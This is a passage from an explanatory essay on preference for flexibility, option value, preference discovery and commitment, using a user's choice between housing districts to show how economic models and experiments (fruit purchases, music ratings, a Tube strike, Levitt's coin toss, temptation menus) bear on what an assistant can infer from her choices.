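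The calculation needs a probability for each taste. Kreps's theory neither assumes these probabilities nor provides a way to find them, so someone has to supply the 0.6 at the start. The assistant could ask the user for her estimate or look at where people with similar histories settled, but neither method is very reliable. For a year's stay this hardly matters, because every p from 0.5 to 0.95 leads to the same decision.

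The gap between 10 and 4 deserves more care. If the wrong district were only half a point a month worse than the right one, she would gain 11 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 2.2 from knowing her taste, less than she would give up for the trial. The OECD chapter describes a similar finding for tropical forests in Costa Rica, where option value justified more conservation but mattered considerably less than getting the ordinary valuations right.

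The assistant can also look for a contract that makes commitment less final. Suppose a landlord in the quiet district will let the user leave a year's lease after a month for a fee. She would pay the fee only if quiet turned out not to suit her, which has a chance of 0.4. If the fee is below 7.5, the lease is a cheaper trial on average than the furnished room, which costs a certain 3.

### Learning by waiting and learning by use

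The neutral lodging is worth 112 or 88 depending on whether the user's taste becomes clear while she lives there. Arrow and Fisher assumed that information about the land would arrive with time, whether or not anyone developed it. Fisher and Hanemann call this independent learning, as opposed to dependent learning, in which development itself produces the information. Freeman raised the dependent case in 1984, and Miller and Lad raised it separately in *Flexibility, Learning, and Irreversibility in Environmental Decisions*. If only development can reveal what development is worth, the case for some development becomes stronger, even though it is irreversible. For example, an oil company has to drill exploratory wells to learn whether there is oil off the California coast.

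Fisher and Hanemann accepted the point but thought it rarely applied to conservation, where the main unknown is usually the value of the wild land. Biologists can study the medicinal properties of its plants without clearing it. The abstract of the published version, *Quasi-option value* (1987), describes the original result as surprisingly robust. Graham-Tomasi (1993), in *Quasi-Option Value*, concedes that dependent learning undermines the standard result, but adds that people will often learn more by conserving.

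With a person's tastes, the balance probably tips the other way. While she is in the neutral lodging, the user can compare rents and walk around both districts in the evening. The walks are independent learning, and she may find out from them whether she likes the bars, but not how she sleeps above one on a work night. If she is unsure about that, two months of waiting will leave her just as unsure, with 88 instead of 91.2. The assistant should therefore ask what she would find out during a delay before it recommends one. Unless prices or circumstances are about to improve, waiting is worthwhile only if it brings new information. Where that information comes only from use, the argument for flexibility favours a trial over a delay.

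Pindyck makes the same point by changing his factory example. Now the firm can build only this year and the factory costs $1,200, so building has an expected loss of $100. But for $50 the firm can research the market and learn which way the price will go. It should buy the research and build only if the price will rise, a plan with an expected profit of $150. He credits the general argument to Roberts and Weitzman (1981), who studied projects in which each stage reveals more about the value of the finished product, as prototypes do for a new aircraft. In their model that value is unknown but does not change, so there is nothing to gain by waiting. A user who has a settled taste but has yet to discover it is in a similar position.

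A trial is not always better than waiting. If a month of evening walks would settle the question, waiting one month in neutral lodging would give 6 + 110 = 116, slightly more than the trial. The trial scores higher in the table because the wait in that case is two months.

How much experience the user needs before she knows her taste also matters. Freeman assumed that any development, however small, would reveal everything. Fisher and Hanemann object that the best amount of development depends on how quickly more of it stops adding information. Similarly, a month in the quiet district may not show the user whether she likes it, perhaps because she spends it working late. With a 12-month stay, full knowledge after the first month is worth 26.4, so a trial that costs 3 is worthwhile if it has at least a 12 per cent chance of giving her a clear answer.

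She may also need to try both districts. In *Learning the Krepsian State* (Piermont, Takeoka and Teper, 2016), a person learns how she ranks two things by consuming both, unless her experience of something else reveals the ranking. The housing example avoids this by assuming that exactly one district suits her, so a bad month in one is good news about the other. If she had to spend a month in each, at an extra cost of 3 each time, she would expect 7.6 + 6.4 + 100 − 6 = 108. That is less than 114.6 but still far more than she would expect from committing at once.

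### Tastes that keep moving

So far the user has had one taste to discover and one year in which to use it. Kreps's model is also limited to a single later choice from a menu, and Krishna and Sadowski (2010) note that such models cannot handle a problem like how much to spend and save, where each choice determines the next set of options. The published version, *Dynamic Preference for Flexibility* (2014), extends the theory to an endless series of choices. In each period a temporary shock may change the person's taste, and the probability of each shock depends on the state of the world, which changes over time. The person values an option by adding what she gets from it now to the discounted value of the choices it leaves her. Krishna and Sadowski prove that her behaviour reveals both her beliefs about her future tastes and how heavily she discounts the future. They also show that a stronger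 preference for flexibility corresponds to more spread-out beliefs.

A later paper, *Randomly Evolving Tastes and Delayed Commitment* (2016), links the wish to delay commitment to how far tastes persist from one period to the next. In the housing example, suppose the user's taste is drawn afresh every month, with a 0.6 chance of quiet each time. She would learn nothing about October from a trial in September, so she should not pay for one. But if she knew her taste at the start of each month and could move freely, she would get 10 a month instead of 7.6, so a rental that let her switch would be worth up to 2.4 extra a month, all year. A user with a lasting taste needs flexibility only until she has discovered it. If a user changed her mind twice in the first weeks, an assistant would need to work out whether she was still discovering a lasting taste or had one that kept changing before deciding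 whether to look for a trial or a permanently flexible contract.

Piermont and colleagues observe, though, that information in Krishna and Sadowski's model arrives regardless of what the person consumes. This assumption is reasonable for passing moods, since what someone eats in the morning will not affect whether she can tell in the evening if she wants fish or steak. It fits poorly when she is learning about things she has never tried. Piermont and colleagues give the example of a novice researcher who can discover her talents only by working on different kinds of project. In their own model, the person takes into account that today's choice gives her both enjoyment and information. Dillenberger, Krishna and Sadowski (2023), in *Subjective information choice processes*, add that what a person chooses to learn now can affect what she is able to learn later. If the user spends her first month's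 free evenings inspecting flats, she may be too tired to find out whether she likes going out.

### Options that expire and tastes nobody listed

The sums above assume that both districts will still be available after the trial. Pindyck acknowledges that firms often cannot wait, for instance because a competitor is about to enter the market or a mineral lease is about to expire. The option to wait is worth less as the cost of delay rises.

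By the end of the trial, the district that suits the user may also have no suitable flats left, leaving her to spend the other eleven months in neutral lodging at 6. Each percentage point of that risk takes 0.44 off the value of the trial, so committing at once becomes better when the risk exceeds about 53 per cent, which could happen in a very tight market. The assistant can reduce the risk by booking the trial in a flat whose landlord will let her extend, which protects her if quiet turns out to suit her, and by watching for vacancies in the lively district during the trial.

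Tastes that nobody foresaw are harder to deal with, because the formula averages only over the outcomes on the list. They add to the value of a trial only if the trial can expose them. Suppose there is one chance in ten that neither district suits the user and that she would be happy only by the river, where nobody has thought of looking. The other chances shrink in proportion, to 0.54 for quiet and 0.36 for lively. If the trial month also brings the river to her attention, the advantage of the trial over committing rises from 23.4 to about 27.4. If she learns only that quiet is wrong for her, she will move to the lively district, sometimes mistakenly, and the advantage falls to about 20.8. She therefore has a reason to choose a furnished room from which she will see more of the city, even at a slightly higher rent. The OECD chapter takes a similar view of ignorance in general, that delay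 is useful only if further information can resolve it.

Information is also worthless when it cannot change the decision. Graham-Tomasi shows that, in his model of resource use, the prospect of better information is a reason to stay flexible only if the news could be either good or bad. If the user's new job is in the quiet district and she would live there however much she missed the bars, she has no reason to pay for a trial. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* finds that the effect holds more widely than economists had recognised, but fails for people who are very unwilling to accept a worse period now for a better one later. A user with no savings may be in that position, since she has to pay for the trial in her first month and benefits only afterwards.

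There is some evidence that people value the chance to learn before deciding. The OECD chapter describes a survey by Corrigan, Kling and Zhao (2008) about improving the water in Clear Lake, Iowa. They estimated how much compensation people would need to decide now instead of waiting a year to learn more about what the improvements were worth to them. On average, this compensation was more than 75 per cent of what people would pay for the improvements. The figure is rough because the survey had only 158 respondents. It also concerned a lake, where waiting meant another year of dirty water, while the user has to live somewhere from the first night and can begin some of the learning at once.

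## Finding out what one likes by trying it

The trial month in the lease calculation was worth paying for because living in the quiet district let the user find out whether it suited her. Kreps's theory leaves out this kind of learning, since the person in it learns her taste between choosing a menu and choosing from it, whatever she does in the meantime. In later theories, what a person learns depends on what she consumes, and this changes what an assistant can infer from her choices.

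### What a ride can teach

*Preference discovery and experimentation* (Cooke, 2017) describes a commuter called Alice, who knows how much she likes the bus. Uber has just arrived in her city. She doesn't know whether she would like it, but suspects she would like it less than the bus.

Cooke asks how Alice would rank combinations of a ride today and a menu of rides for tomorrow. If she takes the bus today, she doesn't mind committing to it for tomorrow, perhaps by buying a monthly pass, because another bus ride will teach her nothing about Uber. If she takes Uber today, she would rather keep both options open in case she loves it. In the first case, she is still unsure whether she would like Uber, but she would pay nothing to keep it available because she doesn't expect to learn anything by tomorrow. An assistant could easily mistake this for a settled preference for the bus.

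In Cooke's model, a person who consumes an item learns exactly how much utility it gives her. Let u be one of the tastes she might have, μ(u) its probability and u(c) the utility of item c under that taste. The value of consuming c today and choosing from menu A later is

W(c, A) = Σᵤ μ(u) · [ u(c) + δ · max E( u′(q) | u′(c) = u(c) ) ]

The first term in the brackets is what she enjoys today. The second is the value of her later choice, with the maximum taken over the items q on the menu. By then she has ruled out every taste u′ that does not fit what she felt when she consumed c, so she averages over those that remain. The number δ is the weight on the later choice relative to today's.

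Suppose the bus is worth 6 to Alice. There is a 0.3 chance that she will like Uber, in which case it is worth 10 to her. Otherwise it is worth 2, so its average value is 4.4. The table shows her expected total if she later makes one choice that covers no rides, one ride or ten.

| Later rides | Bus today | Uber today |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 4.4 |
| One | 12 | 11.6 |
| Ten | 66 | 76.4 |

Trying Uber lowers her expected enjoyment of today's ride by 1.6 but raises her enjoyment of each later ride by 1.2 on average, because she will keep using it only if she likes it. With ten rides to come, she should try it even though she expects to prefer the bus.

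In Cooke's example, Alice is about to start a new job within walking distance and takes the bus to her current one. During the day she learns that she will stay at her current company for a few more weeks, and she takes an Uber home. Cooke defines experimentation as passing over an item when one could only enjoy it, but choosing it when one could also use what one learns. An observer who assumed that Alice knew her own tastes would think she had changed her mind. Someone certain of her tastes would never make this pair of choices, so it reveals that Alice is uncertain without anyone having to ask her to rank menus. To recover all her possible tastes, Cooke also needs her choices from some small menus that resemble financial options.

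An assistant is more likely to see this kind of evidence than a complete ranking of menus. Suppose the user spends an evening in the lively district before she signs a lease and turns down an identical evening afterward. She probably went the first time to find out whether she would like living there. But she may have gone to check the night buses. The assistant would have to ask, because Cooke's model assumes that she already knows such facts.

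Cooke also allows a person to learn about one item by trying another. If Alice visits a city where she can only use Lyft, a rival of Uber, she would again want both the bus and Uber on her menu for tomorrow, because someone who likes one car service will probably like the other. Similarly, the user could learn something about the lively district by spending a few nights in a friend's spare room above a bar in another town.

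### Learning a ranking by trying both

Piermont and colleagues assume that people learn less from each experience. In their model, a person who tries two things learns which she prefers, but not by how much. In their example, someone choosing a laptop and a phone thinks she might have any of three tastes.

| Possible taste | Laptops | Phones |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mac over PC | iPhone over Android |
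| 2 | Mac over PC | Android over iPhone |
| 3 | PC over Mac | Android over iPhone |

If she tries both laptops and prefers the PC, she must have taste 3, so she will want the Android phone. If she prefers the Mac, she still doesn't know whether she has taste 1 or taste 2 and has to go by her best guess, say the iPhone. So she wants to leave the choice of phone open until she has tried the laptops. But she needs only two packages, the PC with the Android phone and the Mac with the iPhone, and adding the other two combinations wouldn't benefit her.

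Piermont and colleagues call this pattern strategic planning and use it as their main test of whether someone expects to learn only from what she consumes. If she valued the other combinations, she would have to expect news about phones from somewhere other than the laptops. An assistant could apply the same test to a user who wants to postpone a decision until after a trial. If she wants to keep options that no trial result would lead her to choose, she is waiting for some other information, and the assistant should find out what it is.

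Piermont and colleagues also identify the tastes a person thinks she might have, but they use plans that last several periods, where Dekel and colleagues needed lotteries. Suppose the user is choosing among three-month plans. Each plan puts her in the quiet or lively district in the first month, the quiet or riverside district in the second, and the lively or riverside district in the third. The table shows her favourite plan under three possible rankings, each listed with the best district first.

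| Her ranking | Month 1 | Month 2 | Month 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet, lively, riverside | Quiet | Quiet | Lively |
| Lively, riverside, quiet | Lively | Riverside | Lively |
| Riverside, quiet, lively | Quiet | Riverside | Riverside |

If these are the only rankings she thinks possible, a menu of these three plans includes everything she could want, and the plan "quiet, quiet, riverside" would add nothing. If she thinks she might rank the districts quiet, riverside, lively, she would pay to have that plan on the menu, because it would be her favourite under that ranking. The method works only if her taste stays the same from month to month, so it could mislead an assistant whose user likes a change of scene.

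### Ten invented fruits

Cooke's Alice and the laptop buyer both foresee what they might learn and plan around it. Real people may be less careful, and even careful people may stop trying new things before they have learned all their tastes, since each attempt means giving up something they already enjoy. *A Theory of Preference Discovery* (Delaney, Jacobson and Moenig, 2025) shows that, for this reason, people learn some of their tastes over time and never learn others. People are less likely to learn a taste if they are impatient, risk-averse, poor or short-lived. The goods that tend to stay untried are rare, expensive, sold only in large quantities or unappealing at first sight, and a flat in an unfamiliar district can be all four.

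Delaney and colleagues had already tested several of these ideas in an online experiment, reported in *Preference Discovery*. They gave 646 people on Mechanical Turk an imaginary life of 10 or 20 rounds. In each round, participants could buy three items, or six if they were in the richer group. Bread was always available and always worth 65 points. The other items were ten invented fruits, five with a 50 per cent chance of being on sale in any round and five with a 25 per cent chance.

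Each fruit had a fixed value between 50 and 80 points, drawn separately for each participant. Participants at first saw only a guess, which was the true value plus or minus a random amount of up to 25 points for some participants and up to 49 for others. Once a participant had bought one unit of a fruit, the software replaced the guess with the true value. Participants received a dollar for every thousand points and earned $4.80 on average, plus 50 cents for a questionnaire.

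The share of goods participants had tried rose quickly, then levelled off at around 87% towards round 20, although by then the software had offered the average participant 98.5% of them. Of the participants with 10-round lives, 15.9% tried everything, compared with 50.2% of those with 20-round lives. Participants with more to spend tried more, and a fruit on sale in half the rounds was about 11 percentage points more likely to have been tried than one on sale in a quarter.

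People experimented, but less systematically than Alice. Someone with 20 rounds ahead of her gains more from early knowledge than someone with 10, yet participants with long lives tried fewer goods in the first round than those with short lives. Delaney and colleagues have no explanation for this. After the first round, however, participants with long lives learned faster.

The experiment also recorded choice reversals, in which a participant bought more of one good than another in one round and did the opposite later. Reversals became steadily rarer from the sixth round onwards. Including rounds 2 to 5 removes this decline, probably because participants had few earlier choices to contradict in those rounds. Participants' beliefs settled more clearly than their choices. Those with 20-round lives corrected almost one value per round in rounds 2 to 6, but only about one every twelve rounds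 in rounds 15 to 18. In the last three rounds, 86% of them tried nothing new.

### Settled choices and gloomy guesses

Suppose a participant guesses that one of the fruits is worth 60 points when it is actually worth 78. Bread is worth 65, so she buys bread, and nothing she sees afterwards gives her a reason to reconsider. Her choices are consistent, but she loses 13 points each time she buys bread instead of the fruit.

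Many participants ended up in this position. By the end of the 20-round lives, 32.8% had tried every fruit that looked better than bread but had not found all the fruits that really were better. Some of them might still have tried a fruit that looked worse. The share fell to 12.4% when Delaney and colleagues counted only people who had also tried every fruit that could conceivably be worth trying. The true share is probably closer to 32.8%, because most participants had stopped trying new fruits by then.

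An assistant should therefore consider what a user has tried as well as what she has chosen. If she has rented three times in quiet districts but never lived anywhere lively, her choices are weak evidence that quiet suits her best.

The mistakes that remain also tend to be underestimates. A participant who guessed too high usually bought the fruit and discovered her mistake, but if she guessed too low, she left the fruit alone and didn't correct her guess. At the start of the experiment, the guesses were right on average. By the end of 20 rounds, participants undervalued the fruits they had never tried by an average of 15.34 points, half the distance between the worst possible fruit and the best. This can happen without a pessimistic temperament, because the guesses for untried fruits stayed the same while participants gradually tried the fruits they had overrated.

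Participants lost little as a result. In the last of 20 rounds, they earned 95.4% of what they could have earned with full knowledge of their values. Some of the shortfall came from carelessness, since in 21% of choices people bought something they knew was worse than another good on sale. The design also limited possible losses, because no fruit was worth over 15 points more than bread. Delaney and colleagues expect larger losses with houses, jobs and partners, which people cannot sample in small amounts.

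The great advantage of assigned values is that the experimenters know exactly what a participant missed, which nobody can know about a user who has never lived above a bar. But the participants learned their values by reading a number, which a single purchase made exact, rather than by tasting anything. The experiment therefore shows what happens when people have fixed tastes and must pay to learn them, as in Plott's hypothesis. It can't show that real tastes are like that, or what happens when a person constructs a preference as she goes.

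### Music people could hear

Experimenters studying tastes that people feel have to offer something people can enjoy in a laboratory. In one experiment in Paris, 140 people, mostly students, each chose a style of music fifty times. After each choice, they heard a minute of it and rated the experience out of ten. Sixty-eight of them chose among pop and rock, classical, rap and R&B, and jazz and blues. The other 72 chose among traditional music from Africa, America, Asia and Europe, which few of them knew. Everyone took home ten tracks selected partly on the basis of their own ratings, so they had a reason to rate honestly.

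Both groups sampled most widely in the first dozen rounds and then narrowed their choices. The group with unfamiliar music narrowed them less, and about half of its members kept choosing almost evenly among all four styles. In the other group, people enjoyed classical music and jazz more than their past listening suggested, and pop and rock less. This looks like the pessimism about untried fruit, but the experimenters estimated people's expectations from how often they had listened to each style before. That estimate could be wrong, since someone may expect to enjoy jazz but avoid it at home because her flatmates hate it.

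Ratings also fell as people heard more of the same. In the group with familiar styles, the average was 5.8 in rounds 13 to 25 and 5.5 in the second half of the experiment. Unlike the invented fruits, real pleasures grow dull, which makes the results of a trial harder to interpret. If the user enjoys the bars in her first week and is tired of them by the fourth, she may have discovered that she dislikes nightlife, or she may just need a few evenings in. An assistant could ask her again after a break.

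Wide sampling at the start had no clear benefit either. Among people choosing familiar styles, those who explored more in the first dozen rounds gave higher average ratings over the whole experiment, 5.68 against 5.43. With unfamiliar music, both groups averaged 4.87, because the explorers spent more of their time on music they did not like. Participants decided for themselves how much to explore, so personality may account for some of the difference. Those who scored high on openness to experience explored several times as much as those who scored low.

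The ratings are closer than points on a screen to what matters for an assistant, but there is no true value to check them against. Nobody can tell how much a listener would have enjoyed the styles she avoided, or whether someone who warmed to a style had liked it all along or acquired the taste during the session.

### A strike on the Underground

Outside the laboratory, researchers rarely see people try something they would not have chosen. A strike on the London Underground on 5 and 6 February 2014 closed 171 of its 270 stations for at least part of the time, and many commuters had to find another way to work. *The Benefits of Forced Experimentation* (Larcom, Rauch and Willems, 2015) used electronic ticket records to follow 18,113 people who travelled every weekday morning. It compared those who changed their usual journey during the strike with those who did not.

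Among commuters who had made the same journey on all ten mornings before the strike, the share who had switched by 14 February was 5.4 percentage points higher for those whose journeys the strike had changed. One commuter in the wider sample had always started from Sydenham, tried Elverson Road station during the strike, alternated between the two for a while and then settled on Elverson Road. This commuter seems to have been trying both stations in order to rank them, as Piermont and colleagues describe.

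Larcom and colleagues prefer the 5.4-point figure, but it may be too high, because some people who changed their journey during the strike may have been considering a change anyway. Larcom and colleagues also compared people by whether the strike had closed their usual station, and found a difference of 2.6 points. That figure may be too low, because the comparison doesn't account for people who were forced off their route when the station where they changed trains closed.

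On average, the affected commuters saved about 20 seconds on a journey of 32 minutes. If the whole saving went to the one in twenty who switched, each of them gained six to seven minutes a trip. The others gained nothing from two days of delays. Trials may often work like this, with a few large gains making up for many disappointments.

Larcom and colleagues then calculated what would justify not having tried the alternative earlier. If the saving lasted four years, trying the best unfamiliar route for a single day would have to cost a commuter about £380 in trouble and lost time. They found this implausible and concluded that people experiment too little, possibly because they are too pessimistic about routes they haven't tried. Beestermöller, Jessen-Thiesen and Sandkamp (2024) studied strikes and switching between forms of transport, and also concluded that customers had been experimenting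 too little.

It is less clear whether the London commuters learned anything about their tastes. The effect was stronger for people in areas where the Underground map distorts distances most, which suggests that they mainly learned how long the alternatives took. An assistant with a timetable could have told them much of that without their having to try the routes. A few may have discovered a taste as well, like the commuter who took a river boat during the strike, enjoyed it and planned to take it home too. The ticket records don't distinguish between the two kinds of learning, and they end a week after the strike.

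### A coin toss for a job or a marriage

Levitt (2020) studied much larger decisions in *Heads or Tails*. He set up a website where undecided people could toss a virtual coin, with one side standing for making a change and the other for leaving things as they were. The study covers 22,511 tosses, including 2,186 about quitting a job and 1,686 about ending a relationship. Levitt surveyed the participants again two and six months later.

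A surprising number of people followed the coin toss. On decisions that outside raters considered important, heads raised the share of people who made the change by 11 percentage points. Six months later, those who got heads were happier on average than those who got tails. From this difference, Levitt estimates that making an important change raised happiness by about 2.2 points on a ten-point scale. The estimate at two months was only 0.6 and statistically indistinguishable from zero.

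People who got heads were about a quarter of a point happier than those who got tails, but only 11 in 100 of them had changed anything because of the coin. Levitt's estimate divides the difference by that share, which in effect attributes all of it to those 11. This is valid if the toss affected happiness only by leading people to change. If heads also made people who would have acted the same way regardless even a tenth of a point happier, the estimate would be almost a full point too high.

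The study provides almost no evidence on the user's own question, whether to move. There were 762 tosses about moving, and after two months the coin had made almost no difference to who had moved. The estimate is calculated by dividing by that difference, so it comes out as a gain of 56 points on the ten-point scale, with a standard error of 451. At six months, the estimate is a more reasonable 3.2, but its standard error is 2.8, so moving might have helped a great deal or not at all.

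The participants were also unusual. Most had heard of the site through *Freakonomics*, the franchise Levitt co-founded, and they tended to be young, male and highly educated. The number of surveys they returned fell from 13,935 at two months to 8,159 at six, partly because the study ended before some of the later ones were due. People who had followed the coin may have been more willing to reply.

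Levitt's main finding is that people on the verge of a major change may be too cautious. Unlike the London study, his study measured how satisfied people felt, and the coin toss made the comparison fairer than one between people who chose for themselves. But a person who leaves a miserable job can become happier without learning anything about her tastes. Many of these changes were also commitments rather than trials, since few people can quit a job for a month and then return to it. The result gives an assistant reason to question a user's hesitation, but little reason to push her into a commitment such as a lease.

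### Which untried options to suggest

If the user expects to like something more than what she has, she will probably try it without help. An assistant can add more by suggesting things that she expects to like slightly less but knows little about. Suppose her usual Saturday is worth 7 to her, and she expects a pottery class and a jazz night to be worth 6 each. She is fairly sure about pottery, which could be a 5 or a 7. Jazz is equally likely to be a 2 or a 10. Trying either one would make that Saturday worse by 1 on average. Pottery can't beat her usual Saturday, but there is an even chance that jazz will, and she could then keep going and improve every later Saturday by 3.

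The assistant may also be able to tell when a guess is too low. In the fruit experiment, no fruit was worth less than 50, so any guess below 50 had to be an underestimate. If the user expects to hate the lively district but nearly everyone with a similar history has found it at least tolerable, her guess is probably too low as well. How much the assistant should raise it depends on how closely her tastes resemble theirs. The assistant should not add a fixed amount to its estimate of everything she has avoided, since she may have good reasons for avoiding some of it.

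Rare options deserve attention because she may never notice them. An assistant that monitors listings can tell her when a room comes up in a district where few do. It can also look for small samples of things that usually come in large quantities. A night in a guest house above a bar costs much less than a month in the lively district. She would learn more from a Tuesday night with work the next morning than from a Saturday night, which she already knows from her holidays. When two trials cost about the same, the better one is usually the one that also helps her judge other options, as Alice learned about Uber by trying Lyft.

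A user with little money has more to lose from a bad month, and the low-income participants in the fruit experiment tried fewer goods. For such a user, the assistant should therefore look first for trials that are free or that a landlord will refund.

The order in which suggestions arrive can also affect what she discovers. *Preference Discovery in University Admissions* reports that applicants to German universities accept early offers more often than later ones, although the early offers are no more desirable and do not expire. It attributes this to the effort of finding out what one likes, and proposes sending the early offers in a batch. If an assistant tells the user about a room in the quiet district on Monday and one in the lively district on Thursday, she may spend the days in between looking into the first and never give the second the same attention. The assistant would do better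 to present both together.

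## Why people commit: temptation, delay and the burden of open choices

Trials and suggestions give the user more options, but sometimes she wants fewer. Suppose she is studying for a professional exam in March and picks the quiet flat because the lively district has a bar on every corner. She could live in the lively district and stay in every night, but she would pay to have the bars out of reach. Kreps's monotonicity axiom rules out this preference because it requires a menu to be at least as good as any smaller menu it contains.

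### Plans that a person will not keep

Strotz (1955) was the first economist to formalise the value of commitment, in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*. In his model, a person makes a plan and later prefers to depart from it, despite having learned nothing new. Economists now often use a simple version, quasi-hyperbolic discounting, in which a person multiplies the value of everything after the present by a number β below 1.

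Suppose β is 0.5 for the user. An evening at the bar gives her a benefit of 5 that night and a loss of 8 in March, because she has studied less. A week beforehand, both are in the future, so she halves both, compares 2.5 with 4, and plans to stay in. On the night, she halves only the loss, compares 5 with 4, and goes out.

If she foresees this, she can precommit by removing the later choice, for instance by living an hour from the nearest bar. If she can't, she can use the consistent planning Strotz proposed and choose the best plan among those she will actually carry out. For example, she might study before work, when the bars are closed.

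The user has different preferences when planning than when going out, and the model doesn't specify which should count. Removing the bar as an option helps the user who plans but harms the same user who later goes out.

### Resisting has a price

*Temptation and Self-Control* (Gul and Pesendorfer, 2001) keeps a person's preferences fixed and treats temptation as something that makes the person worse off. In its example, a woman wants a vegetarian lunch but knows in the morning that she will crave a hamburger by midday. She can go to a vegetarian restaurant, or go to one that also serves hamburgers and resist the temptation. She may well need self-control even at the vegetarian restaurant, since it has an unhealthy dessert.

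They give each item two numbers. The first, u, is what the item is worth to her when it is the only thing on the menu. The second, v, is how tempting it is. The value of menu A is then

U(A) = max [u(x) + v(x)] − max v(y)

where x and y each range over the items on A. She picks the item with the highest sum of u and v. Her self-control cost is the gap in v between the most tempting item on the menu and the one she picks.

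Suppose an evening of study gives the user u = 6 and v = 0, and an evening at the bar gives u = 1 and v = 4.

| Menu | What she does | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Study | Studies | 6 |
| Study, bar | Studies, at a self-control cost of 4 | 6 − 4 = 2 |
| Bar | Goes out | 5 − 4 = 1 |

The quiet flat offers her the first menu and the lively flat the second. She would study in either, but in the lively flat she would spend the evening resisting the bar. In Strotz's model, a person who expects to resist has no reason to pay for the quiet flat. If the bar's v were 6, she would give in, and the second menu would be worth 7 − 6 = 1, the same as the bar alone. Gul and Pesendorfer treat Strotz's case as a limit in which self-control is so hard that nobody exercises it.

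Their main axiom, set betweenness, replaces monotonicity. If a person likes menu A at least as much as menu B, she likes the merged menu no more than A and no less than B. The reasoning is that only the item she picks and the item that tempts her most matter, and each was already on A or B. The axiom can fail if temptations accumulate, so that a bar and a concert together are harder to resist than either alone.

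Since her preferences do not change between morning and evening, removing the bar from her options makes her better off without qualification. Gul and Pesendorfer also show that the wish for commitment and the ability to resist temptation can vary independently. If a user asks an assistant to hide the bar listings, the assistant should not conclude that she has little willpower.

### Wanting both at once

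A person who satisfies set betweenness never strictly prefers two menus combined to each menu alone, so she can't want flexibility in Kreps's sense. But real users can want both flexibility and commitment. Suppose a user is equally likely to come home rested or drained. Studying is worth 6 to her if she is rested and 1 if she is drained, while a walk is worth 3 if she is rested and 4 if she is drained. Neither activity tempts her. Going to the bar has a value of u = 1 and a temptation of v = 2 in both states.

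| Menu | Rested | Drained | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study | 6 | 1 | 3.5 |
| Walk | 3 | 4 | 3.5 |
| Study, walk | 6 | 4 | 5 |
| Study, walk, bar | 4 | 2 | 3 |

A user might most like to have two options for the evening, but prefer either one alone to a choice between both and a bar. She can then consistently ask the assistant to leave her evenings open and to keep her away from bars.

It is hard to tell the two motives apart from a record of the user's choices. *Temptation Driven Preferences* separates them by assuming that a person may be uncertain about what will tempt her but not about what she truly prefers. With the two districts, the user is uncertain about which she truly prefers.

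### How much freedom to leave

In *Commitment vs. Flexibility*, Amador, Werning and Angeletos (2006) ask which restrictions a person should impose on herself when she expects both to be tempted and to learn something about her tastes. In their model, she divides money between spending now, c, and saving for later, k. Beforehand, she wants to maximise the average of θU(c) + W(k), where U and W are the utilities of spending and saving, and θ is a taste shock that makes present spending more or less valuable. When the time comes, she instead maximises θU(c) + βW(k), where β is less than 1 because she is tempted to spend now. Only she knows θ.

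She could write a contract that set her spending for each value of θ if an outsider could check that value. Since no outsider can, a rule that lets her spend more in a month when going out really matters will also let her spend more when she is merely tempted.

Suppose the user has £900 for two months and asks the assistant to keep her from spending too much in the first. Let θ be equally likely to take any value from 0.5 to 1.5, β be 0.8, and both utilities be logarithmic. The assistant's best restriction is to set aside £400 for the second month and leave her free to spend the rest.

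| Value of going out this month | Spending she wanted in advance | Spending with no rule | Spending with £400 set aside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low (θ = 0.5) | £300 | £346 | £346 |
| Average (θ = 1) | £450 | £500 | £500 |
| High (θ = 1.5) | £540 | £587 | £500 |

A tempted person with taste θ spends like an untempted person with taste θ/β. Once θ is above 1.2, the user spends as if it were above 1.5, the highest taste she can have. None of her possible tastes would justify that much spending, so freedom in that range doesn't benefit her. The best limit starts to bind even earlier, at the taste θ* for which θ*/β equals the average of all tastes from θ* upwards. Here θ* is 1, because 1/0.8 and the average of the tastes from 1 to 1.5 are both 1.25. If β were 0.6, the assistant should set aside about £434, and the limit would bind in 86% of cases instead of half.

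Some minimum level of savings is always part of the best restriction. It is the whole of it if and only if

F(θ) + (1 − β)θf(θ)

never falls as θ rises to θ*. Here F(θ) is the probability that her taste is θ or lower, and f is the density, which shows how common each taste is. The condition fails if the density drops too steeply. With β at 0.5, the density may fall by at most about 3% for each 1% rise in θ, and with β at 0.9, by about 11%. A simple minimum is therefore most likely to be enough when temptation is mild.

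Where the density drops too steeply, forbidding some amounts in the middle would help. People who would have chosen those amounts then have to choose less or more, and most choose less, as they wanted in advance, because they are close enough to the bottom of the gap. With only two possible tastes, say 0.8 and 1.2, the best rule for anyone whose β is below two-thirds is one fixed budget for both.

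Using the same model, Ambrus and Egorov show in *Commitment-Flexibility Trade-Off and Withdrawal Penalties* that the best contract may include a penalty for early withdrawal, even though the penalty is a pure loss from the planner's point of view. They report that many savers pay such penalties, largely because they suddenly need cash. This supports a user choosing a lease with a break fee over one that can't be ended early.

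### Signing later

Amador and colleagues extend their result to several periods for tastes that are independent from one period to the next. A liking for street life probably lasts longer than one period. *Randomly Evolving Tastes and Delayed Commitment* links this persistence to the wish to sign later, though the link depends on what a person will know at each date.

Suppose the user has to commit to one of two districts for October. A month is worth 10 in the district that suits her and 4 in the other. In August she thinks each is equally likely to suit her. She learns which one she currently prefers at the start of September and again at the start of October, and r is the probability that her preference is the same both times.

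| When she signs for October | Lasting taste (r = 0.9) | Fickle taste (r = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| August | 7 | 7 |
| September | 9.4 | 7 |
| October | 10 | 10 |

If her taste is lasting, waiting until September brings her 2.4 of the possible 3, and she can then sign without much regret. If it is fickle, she gains nothing by September and needs to wait until the last day. An assistant that knows only that she would rather not sign yet can't tell how long she should wait. It could ask whether she felt the same way about the district last month.

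### Who asks to be bound

In *Eliciting temptation and self-control through menu choices*, Toussaert (2018) had 120 people in a New York University laboratory write down a strange event from their lives, and an assistant picked the most entertaining story. The participants' next task was to watch a four-digit number that changed every second for 45 minutes. Five times, a prompt asked for the last number, and each correct answer paid $2. Anyone who read the winning story during the task gave up the pay for one prompt. Before the task, participants ranked three menus: no access to the story, certain access, and a free choice during the task.

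Gul and Pesendorfer associate self-control with ranking no access first, free choice second and certain access last. This was the most common ranking, given by 36% of participants, or 23% once Toussaert took account of what they would pay for their rankings. Only 2.5% ranked the menus as someone sure to give in would. About a third put free choice first, but accounting for willingness to pay halved that share.

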